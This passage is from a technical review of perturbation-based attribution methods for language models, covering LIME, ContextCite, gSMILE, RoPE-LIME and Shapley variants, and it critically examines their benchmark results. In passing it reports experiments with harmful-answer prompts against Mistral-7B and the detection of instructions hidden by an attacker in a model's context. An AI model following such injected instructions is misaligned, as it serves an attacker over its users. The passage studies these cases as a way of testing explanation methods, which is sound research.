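A rewrite also depends on its instructions. One variant of ConceptX asks GPT-4o mini to replace each concept with a neutral word that fits grammatically but isn't close in meaning. In the published examples, "happening" becomes "occurring" and "story" becomes "narrative", which removes almost none of the meaning, while "uninhibited" becomes "restricted", its opposite. A low score may therefore mean that a word didn't matter or that its replacement was a synonym. A third variant replaces concepts with antonyms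 from ConceptNet, which makes it clearer what is being tested. But many nouns have no antonym, and ConceptX replaces those with a random word.

### The assumption that nothing else changed

Whichever procedure they use, explanations based on removal rely on the same argument:

1. Removing the unit changed the output.
2. Nothing else changed.
3. So the unit mattered to the output.

The first premise can be checked by measurement, though random sampling complicates this. The second is harder to defend because deleting "without" also makes the instruction ungrammatical, and the model may be reacting to the broken grammar. Machine-learning researchers call such text out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data the model was trained on.

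Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make this objection more precise. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the word is what changed the prediction, and they reject the common complaint that one can't tell whether the missing word or the strange input was the cause. The problem is that people expect the explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, but on inputs unlike anything in training, the model's behaviour depends partly on accidents, such as its random initial weights. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work, because it conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

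Their example is a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask symbol, so every explanation compares the original prediction with the prediction for that symbol. The symbol never appeared in the training data, so every score depends on a prediction that the classifier was never trained to make.

Hase and colleagues tested which ways of removing tokens disturb a model least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa (a close relative) on two classification datasets, with ten random seeds each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways and compared the drops in accuracy. They removed the same tokens each time, so any difference must come from the method of removal. Replacing the tokens with a mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to them worked best. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower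 with deletion than with blocked attention.

These results may not carry over to chatbots. Outsiders can't block a commercial model's attention to particular tokens. Mask symbols also appeared throughout the initial training of BERT and RoBERTa, while most chatbots were trained to predict the next token. A chatbot is more likely to treat "[MASK]" as a redaction or an unfinished template. The symbol shows that something is missing and roughly where, so the response may be about the gap, as in the dinner example.

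As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with parts removed. Adding such a copy of every training example made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete inputs and only 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. But a person explaining a commercial chatbot from outside can't retrain the model.

### What an infiller adds

Infilling keeps the text fluent, but it replaces one meaning with another. An infiller that turns "without nuts" into "without meat" removes one restriction and adds a new one. This may be why, in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, one infilling method that averaged the classifier's predictions over likely replacements was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best option.

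The opposite problem occurs when the infiller guesses the original word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, studied a method called input marginalization, which replaces a word with each of BERT's suggestions and averages the results according to their probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, $f(x)$ the classifier's output for the original text, and $\bar f$ its average output for the other suggestions. The difference between the original output and the average is

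$$f(x)-\bigl[p\,f(x)+(1-p)\,\bar f\,\bigr]=(1-p)\,\bigl[f(x)-\bar f\,\bigr].$$

In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the score keeps only about 2% of the word's effect, however the classifier uses it. That figure is approximate because the actual method compares log odds, but predictable words still score close to zero. They did so even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. The score therefore depends more on how predictable the word is to BERT than on how the classifier uses it.

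Input marginalization had looked successful because the test used the same kind of removal as the explanation. Pham and colleagues removed the top-ranked words from film reviews and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's remaining confidence, where lower is better. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out with deletion scored 0.424 and input marginalization 0.473. When the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions, the order reversed: leave-one-out scored 0.507 and input marginalization 0.492. In tests that retrained the classifier on texts without the top-ranked words, infilling was never significantly better than deletion.

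Infilling consistently improved LIME's results in the retraining tests, though not its agreement with human annotations. Infilling probably helped because LIME deletes half the words on average, which leaves much more missing text to fill in than when leave-one-out deletes a single word.

### Fluent rewrites with LIME-LLM

If a small infiller helps LIME, a large language model might help more. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, developed this idea. An earlier method, LLiMe, had a language model paraphrase the whole text, but a paraphrase changes many things at once, so the surrogate can't tell which change mattered. LIME-LLM instead fixes in advance which words may change:

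1. It chooses a pattern of words to keep and words to replace, favouring the replacement of words that already seem important.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes exactly one fluent text for each pattern and keeps the other words verbatim.
3. For half of the 20 texts, the instructions are to preserve the classifier's label. For the other half, they are to push it towards a different label, without using synonyms for important words.
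4. The classifier labels all the texts, and LIME-LLM fits a weighted linear surrogate to the results, as in ordinary LIME. The weights combine word overlap with embedding similarity.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They explained BERT classifiers, using only texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5.

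| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (scores groups of words) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients (needs model internals) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM leads in every column, but LIME's figures are suspiciously low. Mihaila and colleagues write that broken sentences provide "no signal" about grammar. Without any signal, though, LIME would score near 0.5, and it scored 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. On the hateful and offensive posts, reversing it would give 0.664, also above LIME-LLM. Something systematic must have pushed the marked words down the ranking, perhaps scores that counted towards the opposite label. The reported 135%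 gain over LIME on ungrammatical sentences is therefore weak evidence that fluent rewrites help. The comparison with SHAP is more informative, and LIME-LLM's lead there is smaller. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, SHAP even beats LIME-LLM on film reviews, by 0.455 to 0.425.

The benchmark also measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness to the classifier. Claude probably has a good idea of which words people consider hateful or negative. It is told to preserve or flip the label, so its own judgement about what carries the label shapes the data used to fit the surrogate. If "terrible" is to be replaced, "great" will probably flip the label and "poor" will preserve it, so the score for "terrible" depends on how often Claude is told to do each. The second premise fails again, because the rewriter adds evidence for a label on purpose.

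All these results concern classification, and Mihaila and colleagues say they have not evaluated LIME-LLM on generative models. Extending it to a chatbot would require someone to define labels for the responses, such as "refuses" and "complies", because a free-form response has no label to preserve or flip. Rewriting can also fail on harmful text. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to the language model's safety filters. The same could happen when someone tries to explain why a chatbot answered a harmful prompt.

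### Clumsy prompts are normal

One reply to the unnatural-input objection is that users often send broken text. Someone in a hurry may type "suggest dinner no nuts", and the training data of a chatbot trained on a large part of the web includes plenty of similar writing. A prompt with a missing word may therefore be ordinary input for a chatbot, even if it would be unusual for a classifier trained on edited sentences. The nearest evidence is Pham and colleagues' finding that deleting one word reduced classifiers' accuracy only marginally.

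This reply works well for leave-one-out and for units whose removal leaves a readable prompt, but it is less convincing for LIME. LIME might remove half the words from "Suggest a quick dinner for six people without nuts and include a shopping list", leaving "a dinner six without and shopping list", which few users would send. Even a realistic prompt may differ from the original in more than one way. A person who types "suggest a dinner nuts" probably wants nuts, so a chatbot that suggests a nut roast has responded sensibly to a different request.

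### Comparisons on language models

Amara and colleagues compared deletion, neutral replacement and antonyms as ways of computing ConceptX scores. In the film-review experiment, they asked each language model for the sentiment of a sentence and computed the scores. They then deleted the top-ranked word and measured the change in sentiment with the separate classifier, where a larger change was better.

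| Model explained | Deletion | Neutral replacement | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.232 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.246 |

No option is best in every case, but deletion beats neutral replacement on three of the four models. The best option for each model stayed the same when the test replaced the top-ranked word with an antonym instead of deleting it, so the result isn't explained only by the test also deleting words. However, the task is effectively classification, since the response is only a sentiment.

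In a second experiment, on open-ended responses, Amara and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 1,113 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and 46.3% succeeded. Deleting the top-ranked word reduced the rate to 24.2% when ConceptX had computed its scores by deletion and 28.1% when it had used neutral replacements. Deleting a random word reduced it to 38.3%. Replacing the top-ranked word with an antonym left almost no difference between the two versions (30.8% and 30.9%). These experiments test only whether a method finds one influential word, not whether it ranks the rest of the prompt correctly.

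There is less evidence on infilling and masks. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* reports that filling gaps with BERT brought no measurable benefit over dropping the words, but gives no figures. Amara and colleagues cite their own earlier work on text generation, where evaluation results did not differ significantly whether words were deleted, replaced with default tokens or replaced with random words. So far, deletion has compared well with more elaborate replacements on language models, even though it produces the least natural text.

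## LIME-style attribution for generated text

Leave-one-out needs only a scalarizer, a list of units and a removal rule. LIME also requires choosing which combinations of units to remove and how to fit the surrogate to the results. These choices matter more for generated text than for classifiers, because every query runs a large model and a prompt can contain hundreds of sentences. Researchers have tried schemes ranging from removing two or three units at a time to removing half of them.

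### Linking input words to output words

One adaptation is older than today's chatbots. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, explained systems that turn one text into another, such as translators. They did not reduce the output to a single number. Instead, they estimated the effect of every input word on every output word, in three steps:

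1. A variational autoencoder writes variants of the input. This is a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs the sentence from it. Adding some noise to the vector yields a similar sentence, so "Students said they looked forward to his class" might become "Students said they looked forward to his history".
2. The black box processes each variant. For each word of the original output, a logistic regression then predicts whether the word still appears, given which of the original input words remain.
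3. The coefficients form a network of links between input and output words. An algorithm divides this network into groups while cutting links of as little total weight as possible, and each group becomes one part of the explanation.

For output word $y_j$, the regression in the second step is

$$P(y_j\in\tilde y\mid\tilde x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\theta_j^{\top}\phi(\tilde x)\bigr)},$$

where $\tilde x$ is a variant of the input and $\tilde y$ the resulting output. As in LIME, $\phi(\tilde x)$ is a row of ones and zeros that marks which original words are present, and $\theta_j$ contains one coefficient per input word. The regression also estimates how uncertain each coefficient is, and the grouping takes this into account. Since the method only checks whether a word appears, text-only access is enough. One of the three English–German translators in the experiments was a person.

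Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's most convincing test used a bias they had planted. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs whose French side used informal forms such as "tu", and added "However" to the start of each English sentence. They mixed these with a million pairs whose English side did not contain the word. A model trained on this data translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu". The explanation linked "However" strongly to "tu", and without "However" the model switched to the formal register. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking explanation because they knew the cause in advance.

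The method also revealed a weakness in a dialogue system that gave some sensible answers. The system replied "I don't know" to the question "What do you mean it doesn't matter?", but only "What" and "you" had much influence on the reply. This suggests that the system had memorised stock answers to question words.

The method has the same weakness as infilling. When "history" replaces "class", any effect of "history" counts as an effect of losing "class". The noisier variants also stop making sense, as in "What having they: visit to his language?" An output word also counts as lost even if the system chose a synonym.

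Miglani and colleagues extended the Captum library, which includes LIME among several methods, to language models in 2023 and let users choose the replacements. In the prompt about Dave the lawyer, a user can replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor", or tie the city and the state together so that they change as one unit. The coefficient for "Palm Coast" then measures the effect of that city compared with Seattle. Choosing replacements by hand is practical for one sentence but not for a news article.

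### C-LIME and coarse-to-fine refinement

MExGen, the framework from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, targets long inputs. By default, LIME makes thousands of queries regardless of the text's length and may remove any number of units at once. MExGen's variant, C-LIME, limits both numbers. It works as follows:

1. It treats each sentence as a unit.
2. It removes a few sentences at a time, at most two or three, and queries the model on each shortened text. The number of queries is a fixed multiple of the number of units, typically 5 or 10.
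3. It converts each result to a number with a scalarizer.
4. It fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares. All the removals of one sentence together get the same total weight as all the removals of two, and likewise for three. In the experiments there was no complexity penalty, so every sentence received a score.
5. It divides the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeats steps 2 to 4 on the resulting mixture of large and small units.

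For DistilBART, the small summariser, step 5 refined at most three sentences, and only those that scored in the top third of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

Suppose an article has 30 sentences, each with five phrases and 20 words, and C-LIME refines three sentences into phrases. At ten queries per unit, the costs are:

| Procedure | Units | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, first pass (sentences) | 30 | 300 |
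| C-LIME, second pass (27 sentences, 15 phrases) | 42 | 420 |
| C-LIME, both passes | – | 720 |
| C-LIME on every phrase | 150 | 1,500 |
| C-LIME on every word | 600 | 6,000 |
| Leave-one-out, both passes | 30, then 42 | 72 |

At five queries per unit, the C-LIME figures would be half as large. Refinement uses less than half the queries needed to score every phrase, but the second pass misses important phrases in sentences that the first pass ranked too low.

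Even 360 queries take a lot of compute for a large model. For models such as the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, the MExGen experiments ranked the sentences by leave-one-out and refined the top quarter. C-LIME then made as many queries as the whole article had phrases. For the example article, this means 30 queries in the first pass and 150 in the second.

### What the regression adds to leave-one-out

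The MExGen experiments compared these methods by the area under the perturbation curve (AUPC). PartitionSHAP, a Shapley-based method from the SHAP library, received at least as many queries as C-LIME. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages.

| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
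| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

C-LIME beats PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where C-LIME is still ahead for the first 5% of tokens. According to the paper, PartitionSHAP may do better there because it removes larger parts of the text at once, which could help it find larger changes once more of the text is missing. The two methods also divide the text differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring algorithm.

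A comparison with Captum's version of LIME isolates the effect of staying close to the original text. Both methods explained DistilBART's XSUM summaries using the same units and number of queries, and C-LIME's perturbation curve was clearly higher. This supports staying close to the original, although the result comes from one small model.

C-LIME outperforms leave-one-out by at most about 4%, and in one row it has no lead. For DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, C-LIME made about ten times as many queries as leave-one-out to get that lead. For the other models, C-LIME used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to refine, so the two methods were bound to give similar results.

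In principle, a regression has two advantages over leave-one-out. Each unit is removed many times, alongside different units, so one oddly worded response has less influence on its score. A regression can also detect units that matter only in combination. Suppose two of the 30 sentences in a council notice each give Monday as the date a bridge closes, and a chatbot repeats that date. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score near zero, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

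C-LIME is unlikely to do much better, because it seldom removes both sentences about the date. There are 4,060 ways to remove three sentences out of 30, and only 28 of them include both. Even if all 300 queries in the first pass removed three sentences, only about two would be likely to remove the date altogether. Limiting the number of simultaneous removals makes C-LIME behave much like a repeated leave-one-out, which probably explains why the two score similarly. For a first look at a long document, leave-one-out therefore seems the better choice, since it gets similar results with fewer queries.

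### ContextCite: removing half the context

A regression is more attractive when it needs fewer queries than there are units. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) achieves this for the context, the documents that accompany a user's question. Its units are usually sentences, and the question always stays in the prompt.

For each query, ContextCite chooses a subset of the sentences at random, with every subset equally likely, so on average half of the context disappears. It rescores the original response, or a selected statement from it, on what remains and converts the probability to log odds. The surrogate is the solution of

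$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i)-b-w^{\top}v_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{s}|w_s| .$$

Here $v_i$ is the row of ones and zeros showing which sentences query $i$ kept, $g(v_i)$ is the converted probability, and $w_s$ is the score of sentence $s$. The final term is the LASSO penalty, which pushes most scores to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer non-zero scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B generated a response about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite explained it with 32 queries. Leave-one-out would have needed 98 queries, and C-LIME, which uses 5 or 10 per sentence, would have needed 490 or 980. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of 98 scores would fit the 32 results equally well. The penalty selects a set in which few sentences matter, which works if the response does depend on only a few.

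Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on summaries and answers. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by at least a factor of two. Even in long contexts, few sentences were often relevant. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate described the model well. A statement that drew a little on every sentence would be harder to explain, because the penalty would erase many small but real effects.

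Random removal also helps in the bridge example, where two sentences give the date. About eight of 32 queries would remove both. If removing both lowers the converted probability by 4 and removing either alone changes nothing, the regression gives each sentence a score of about 2, or slightly less because of the penalty. A reader would learn from these scores that both sentences matter, but not that either one alone would be enough.

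### Testing ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini to up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They used two measures:

- The top-k drop is the fall in the log probability of a generated statement after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sentences, for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5.
- The linear datamodeling score tests predictions. For each of several random subsets of the context, it adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. It then calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities.

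With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity, and more queries could improve it. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop when $k=1$, because its scores are the drops being compared. The second measure favours ContextCite, because the surrogate learns from the same kind of random removal that the test uses.

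The results seem to conflict with those for C-LIME, which did better than ordinary LIME by removing very little at a time, but each evaluation resembles the method it supports. AUPC removes only the first 20% of tokens, while the linear datamodeling score removes random subsets of the context. The units also differ, since ContextCite removes whole sentences, which leaves the remaining text readable. The MExGen experiments did not include ContextCite, so they don't show which scheme is better under equal conditions.

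ContextCite's scores proved useful in three applications:

- Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its own answer was correct. It distinguished right from wrong answers better than when it had the whole context.
- Generating the answer again from only those sentences improved accuracy on two question-answering datasets.
- When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the context, the sentence containing it received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

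The third result, like the planted "However" in the translation experiment, is direct evidence that the method can find a known cause. But an instruction that takes over the whole response is an unusually strong cause.

### gSMILE: regression on regenerated text

ContextCite needs the probability of the original response, whereas gSMILE works with text-only access. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models.

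gSMILE removes or replaces words in the prompt and has the model write a new response each time. It compares the new response with the original by Word Mover's Distance. This measure represents words as vectors and finds the shortest total distance that the words of one text must travel to match those of the other. Replacing "leaves" with "departs" should therefore cost little.

gSMILE uses the same kind of distance between prompts in LIME's weighting formula, so replacing a word with a synonym counts as a smaller change than replacing it with something unrelated. The surrogate predicts how far the response moves, and a heatmap displays the resulting word scores. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) sets out the same approach.

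gSMILE uses a questionable test to decide which altered prompts to keep. It pools the embeddings of the original and new responses, divides them at random 100,000 times, and checks how often the random division produces a larger distance than the real one. If this happens often, gSMILE excludes the altered prompt because the response didn't change significantly. But an unchanged response is evidence that the missing words didn't matter. If deleting "please" never changes the response, excluding those results discards the best reason to give "please" a low score. The test also doesn't compare repeated responses to the unchanged prompt, so it can't show whether the model might have written something different without the alteration.

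The evaluation also has a problem, because Dehghani and colleagues measured faithfulness by correlating the attribution results for the three models with the models' published benchmark accuracy. A high correlation would mean that gSMILE's explanations look better for more capable models, but not that the highlighted words caused the responses. Three models are also too few for a reliable correlation. gSMILE's other measures include agreement with words that people marked as important and the stability of the scores when the prompt changes slightly.

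### RoPE-LIME: scoring one model's response with another

gSMILE has to regenerate the response for every altered prompt, which is expensive and adds variation in wording. One way around this is to let a cheaper model do most of the work. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, cite AttriBoT, a 2025 method by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, as a precedent. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out more cheaply by caching, which means reusing earlier computations, and by using proxy models.

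RoPE-LIME queries the closed model once to get a response. It then gives a smaller open model altered versions of the prompt, each paired with that same response, and measures how far the open model's predictions for the response move from those it made with the full prompt. A weighted linear regression turns these changes into scores.

RoPE-LIME is named after rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating its vector. It uses these vectors to measure the distance between prompts, so that masking a sentence has less effect on the positions of the others. Its scores are the absolute values of the coefficients, rescaled to sum to one, so they don't show whether a sentence made the response more or less likely.

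Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE on 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, after marking the five most influential words in each question by hand. gSMILE queried GPT-4o mini and RoPE-LIME used the open model Qwen-8B, each with 60 altered prompts per question.

| Agreement with the marked words | gSMILE | RoPE-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (shared words divided by all words in either set) | 0.248 | 0.364 |
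| F1 (balance of precision and recall) | 0.368 | 0.508 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.431 | 0.563 |

RoPE-LIME does best on every measure, but its area under the ROC curve is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from a random ranking, and gSMILE's is below 0.5.

A second experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Annotators had marked the supporting sentences. The experiment compared leave-one-out with Sparse-K, the sampling scheme in RoPE-LIME, which removes several sentences at once.

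| Sentences in the context | Questions | Sparse-K, F1 | Leave-one-out, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.927 | 0.848 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.652 | 0.476 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.546 | 0.302 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.455 | 0.272 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.694 | 0.298 |

The lead is large but partly due to tuning. Picov and Goru tried 18 settings of Sparse-K and, for each row, reported the one that scored best on the same questions used for the comparison. In the last row, which has only 24 questions, the best setting scored 0.694 and the second-best scored 0.476.

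Sparse-K also used more queries than leave-one-out on most rows. Picov and Goru describe its budget, $c\log k$, as logarithmic in the number of sentences, but in the best settings for four or more sentences, $c$ equals the number of sentences. With natural logarithms, a context of 11 sentences needs about 21 queries, compared with 11 for leave-one-out. These queries are cheap because they go to the open model, but the two methods were compared at unequal budgets.

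### Which model does the explanation describe?

RoPE-LIME arguably explains Qwen-8B instead of GPT-4o mini, because it never sends GPT-4o mini an altered prompt. Its scores show which parts of the prompt make the response predictable to Qwen-8B. The text-only scalarizers in MExGen also rely on an auxiliary model, but they use it to compare responses that the explained model wrote to different prompts.

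The two models will often depend on the same sentence, particularly if the answer appears only there. They can differ when the closed model has other sources of information. Suppose a closed model has memorised that a train leaves at 8 and would give that answer without the timetable in the prompt. An open model that hasn't memorised the time needs the timetable to predict "8", so RoPE-LIME gives the timetable a high score. The score is correct for the open model but overstates how much the closed model depends on the timetable.

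The experiments can't resolve the objection because, like the LIME-LLM tests, they measure agreement with human annotations. RoPE-LIME's higher scores may only mean that the open model relies on the words people consider important. gSMILE may have scored lower because regenerated text made its estimates noisy, or because GPT-4o mini didn't rely on the words that Picov and Goru marked. Picov and Goru conclude that good attribution for short inputs doesn't strictly require queries to a closed model, but this follows only if agreement with people is what makes an attribution good.

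A direct test, needing only a few queries per response, would remove the sentences that RoPE-LIME ranks highest and see whether the closed model's response changes more than after removing other sentences. Until someone runs such a test, RoPE-LIME's scores are best treated as a list of candidates to check. For a context of 98 sentences, checking the top five on the closed model would take five queries instead of the 98 that leave-one-out needs, though it would miss any sentence that affects only the closed model's response.

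## Shapley values for generated text

In the notice about the bridge, leave-one-out gave no credit to either sentence that stated the closing date. Prompts that include several documents on one subject are likely to contain such repetition. Shapley values handle this repetition better because they also count what a sentence contributes when its duplicate is missing.

### Sharing credit for a repeated fact

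Suppose the notice has only three sentences, A, B and C. A and B each say that the bridge closes on Monday, and C names the contractor. The scalarizer is 1 if the chatbot answers "Monday" and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for any prompt that contains A or B.

Leave-one-out scores all three sentences at zero, since the answer stays the same whichever one is missing. These scores could be misread as evidence that the answer didn't come from the notice. The Shapley calculation adds the sentences in every possible order. In the three of six orders where A comes before B, adding A changes the value from 0 to 1, and adding B later changes nothing. In the other three, B makes the change. A and B therefore score 1/2 each, and C scores 0 because adding it never changes the value.

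If a third sentence also gave the date, each of the three would score 1/3. A sentence can therefore score low because the prompt repeats its fact many times, even if the answer depends entirely on that fact.

### Cutting the number of subsets

A notice with 30 sentences has 2^30 subsets, or about 1.07 billion. At one response per second, querying them all would take 34 years. Every practical method therefore skips most subsets, and the methods differ in which ones they query.

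To score a unit, L-SHAP, one of the scoring algorithms in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, removes only various combinations of that unit and a few of its neighbours, leaving the rest of the text in place. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of units. L-SHAP works with any scalarizer, so text-only access is enough. The approximation assumes that a unit interacts only with nearby text. L-SHAP can detect that A and B are redundant if they are next to each other, but if they are at opposite ends of a long notice, it always leaves one in place when it removes the other, so both score zero, as with leave-one-out.

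L-SHAP and C-LIME each did better in four of the eight comparisons of perturbation curves, but practitioners in the user study perceived C-LIME as more faithful and preferred its explanations. Perceived faithfulness is weaker evidence than a perturbation test, but it gives no reason to choose L-SHAP.

PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP library, groups neighbouring tokens into spans. It shares the credit among large spans, then divides some of them further, and gives all the tokens in a final span the same score. This amounts to an Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that considers only orders in which the members of a group arrive together. The grouping can give interchangeable sentences different scores. If three sentences state the date and two of them form a group, those two score 1/4 each and the third scores 1/2. PartitionSHAP normally uses output probabilities, but the library also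 supports text-only access. In the comparisons of perturbation curves, it usually did worse than leave-one-out.

### Random sampling in TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) regenerates the response for each subset of the prompt's tokens, so text-only access is enough. It always tests the prompts that lack exactly one token, then adds random subsets. The scalarizer is the cosine similarity between the word counts of the new and the original response, with more weight for rarer words. A token's score is the average similarity for subsets that contain it minus the average for subsets that don't.

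This formula is simpler than Shapley's but gives different results, because it weights every subset equally, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. Applied to all subsets, TokenSHAP's formula yields the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. For three sentences that each state the date, the Banzhaf values are 1/4 each, so they add up to 3/4 instead of 1. The published algorithm also counts one subset too few, presumably because it omits the empty prompt. In the notice with A, B and C, the contractor sentence would then score −1/4 before normalisation, although it never affects the answer.

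With no random subsets, TokenSHAP ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does and misses redundancy altogether. When Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared their estimates with values calculated from all subsets, random subsets improved accuracy only once the method sampled at least 40% of the possible combinations. A 30-token prompt would require more than 400 million queries at that rate, so the improvement is practical only for very short prompts.

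Another test inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words scored lower than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores, which should show no difference on average. About half of TokenSHAP's difference could therefore be an artefact of the test. An inserted word might also deserve a high score, since a strange word in a prompt can change the response.

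Despite its similar name, *TokenShapley* (2025) describes a different method. It avoids random sampling by attributing the response with a nearest-neighbour model, for which exact Shapley values are practical to compute. As with RoPE-LIME, however, it is unclear how well values computed for that model describe the language model itself.

### Reusing computation for long documents

Instead of relying only on fewer queries, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, also make each query cheaper. They explain answers to questions about long collections of documents, in three ways:

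1. TextGenSHAP refines only high-scoring units, as MExGen does, going from documents to sentences to words.
2. It stores the answers that earlier subsets produced. For a new subset, the model checks all the stored answers in a single pass and writes a new one token by token only if none of them matches.
3. Some models encode each document separately. For these, TextGenSHAP encodes the documents once and reuses the results for every subset.

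The table gives the time needed to explain one answer from ten documents, with 100 random orders on a single A100 graphics processor.

| Model | All words | Documents, sentences, then words | With stored answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours |
| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 49 minutes | 10 minutes |

For a third model, which encodes documents separately, reusing the encodings cut the time for document scores from 5.25 minutes to 8.5 seconds. Checking stored answers doesn't change the result, because the model still gives the answer it would have written. But most of the saving in the table comes from skipping words in low-scoring passages, which is an approximation. It is riskier when documents repeat each other, because if ten state the same fact, each gets a small share of the credit and a threshold might exclude them all.

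These shortcuts require control over how the model runs, so they don't work through a commercial interface. A user without that control could still use the first one, but would pay full price for each query.

TextGenSHAP also changes what the scores measure, treating the units as voters because the answers to the altered prompts aren't known in advance. A unit gets credit for an answer whenever adding that unit makes the answer more probable, but decreases don't count. The scores for an answer can therefore add up to more than its probability. Suppose adding one sentence leads the model to answer "Monday", adding a second changes the answer to "Tuesday", and adding a third changes it back. In that order, the first and third sentences each get full credit for "Monday".

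Enouen and colleagues tested whether the document scores were useful for sorting search results. They measured the area under a curve showing how often the top-ranked documents included a relevant one. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, re-sorting raised the area from 84.2 to 88.5. Banzhaf weights reached 88.6 and the model's attention weights reached 88.4, so the exact Shapley weighting hardly matters for this task. On a second dataset, the area fell from 80.2 to 77.3, which Enouen and colleagues attribute to the dataset's sparse relevance labels. The area rose when they added labels generated by a model.

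### Which axioms survive random responses

The axioms behind Shapley values assume that a given subset always has the same value, but a chatbot that samples its responses can return a different one each time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what this does to three of the axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. This is Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.
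- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: a unit that never makes a difference scores zero.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets, new response each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| All subsets, saved responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
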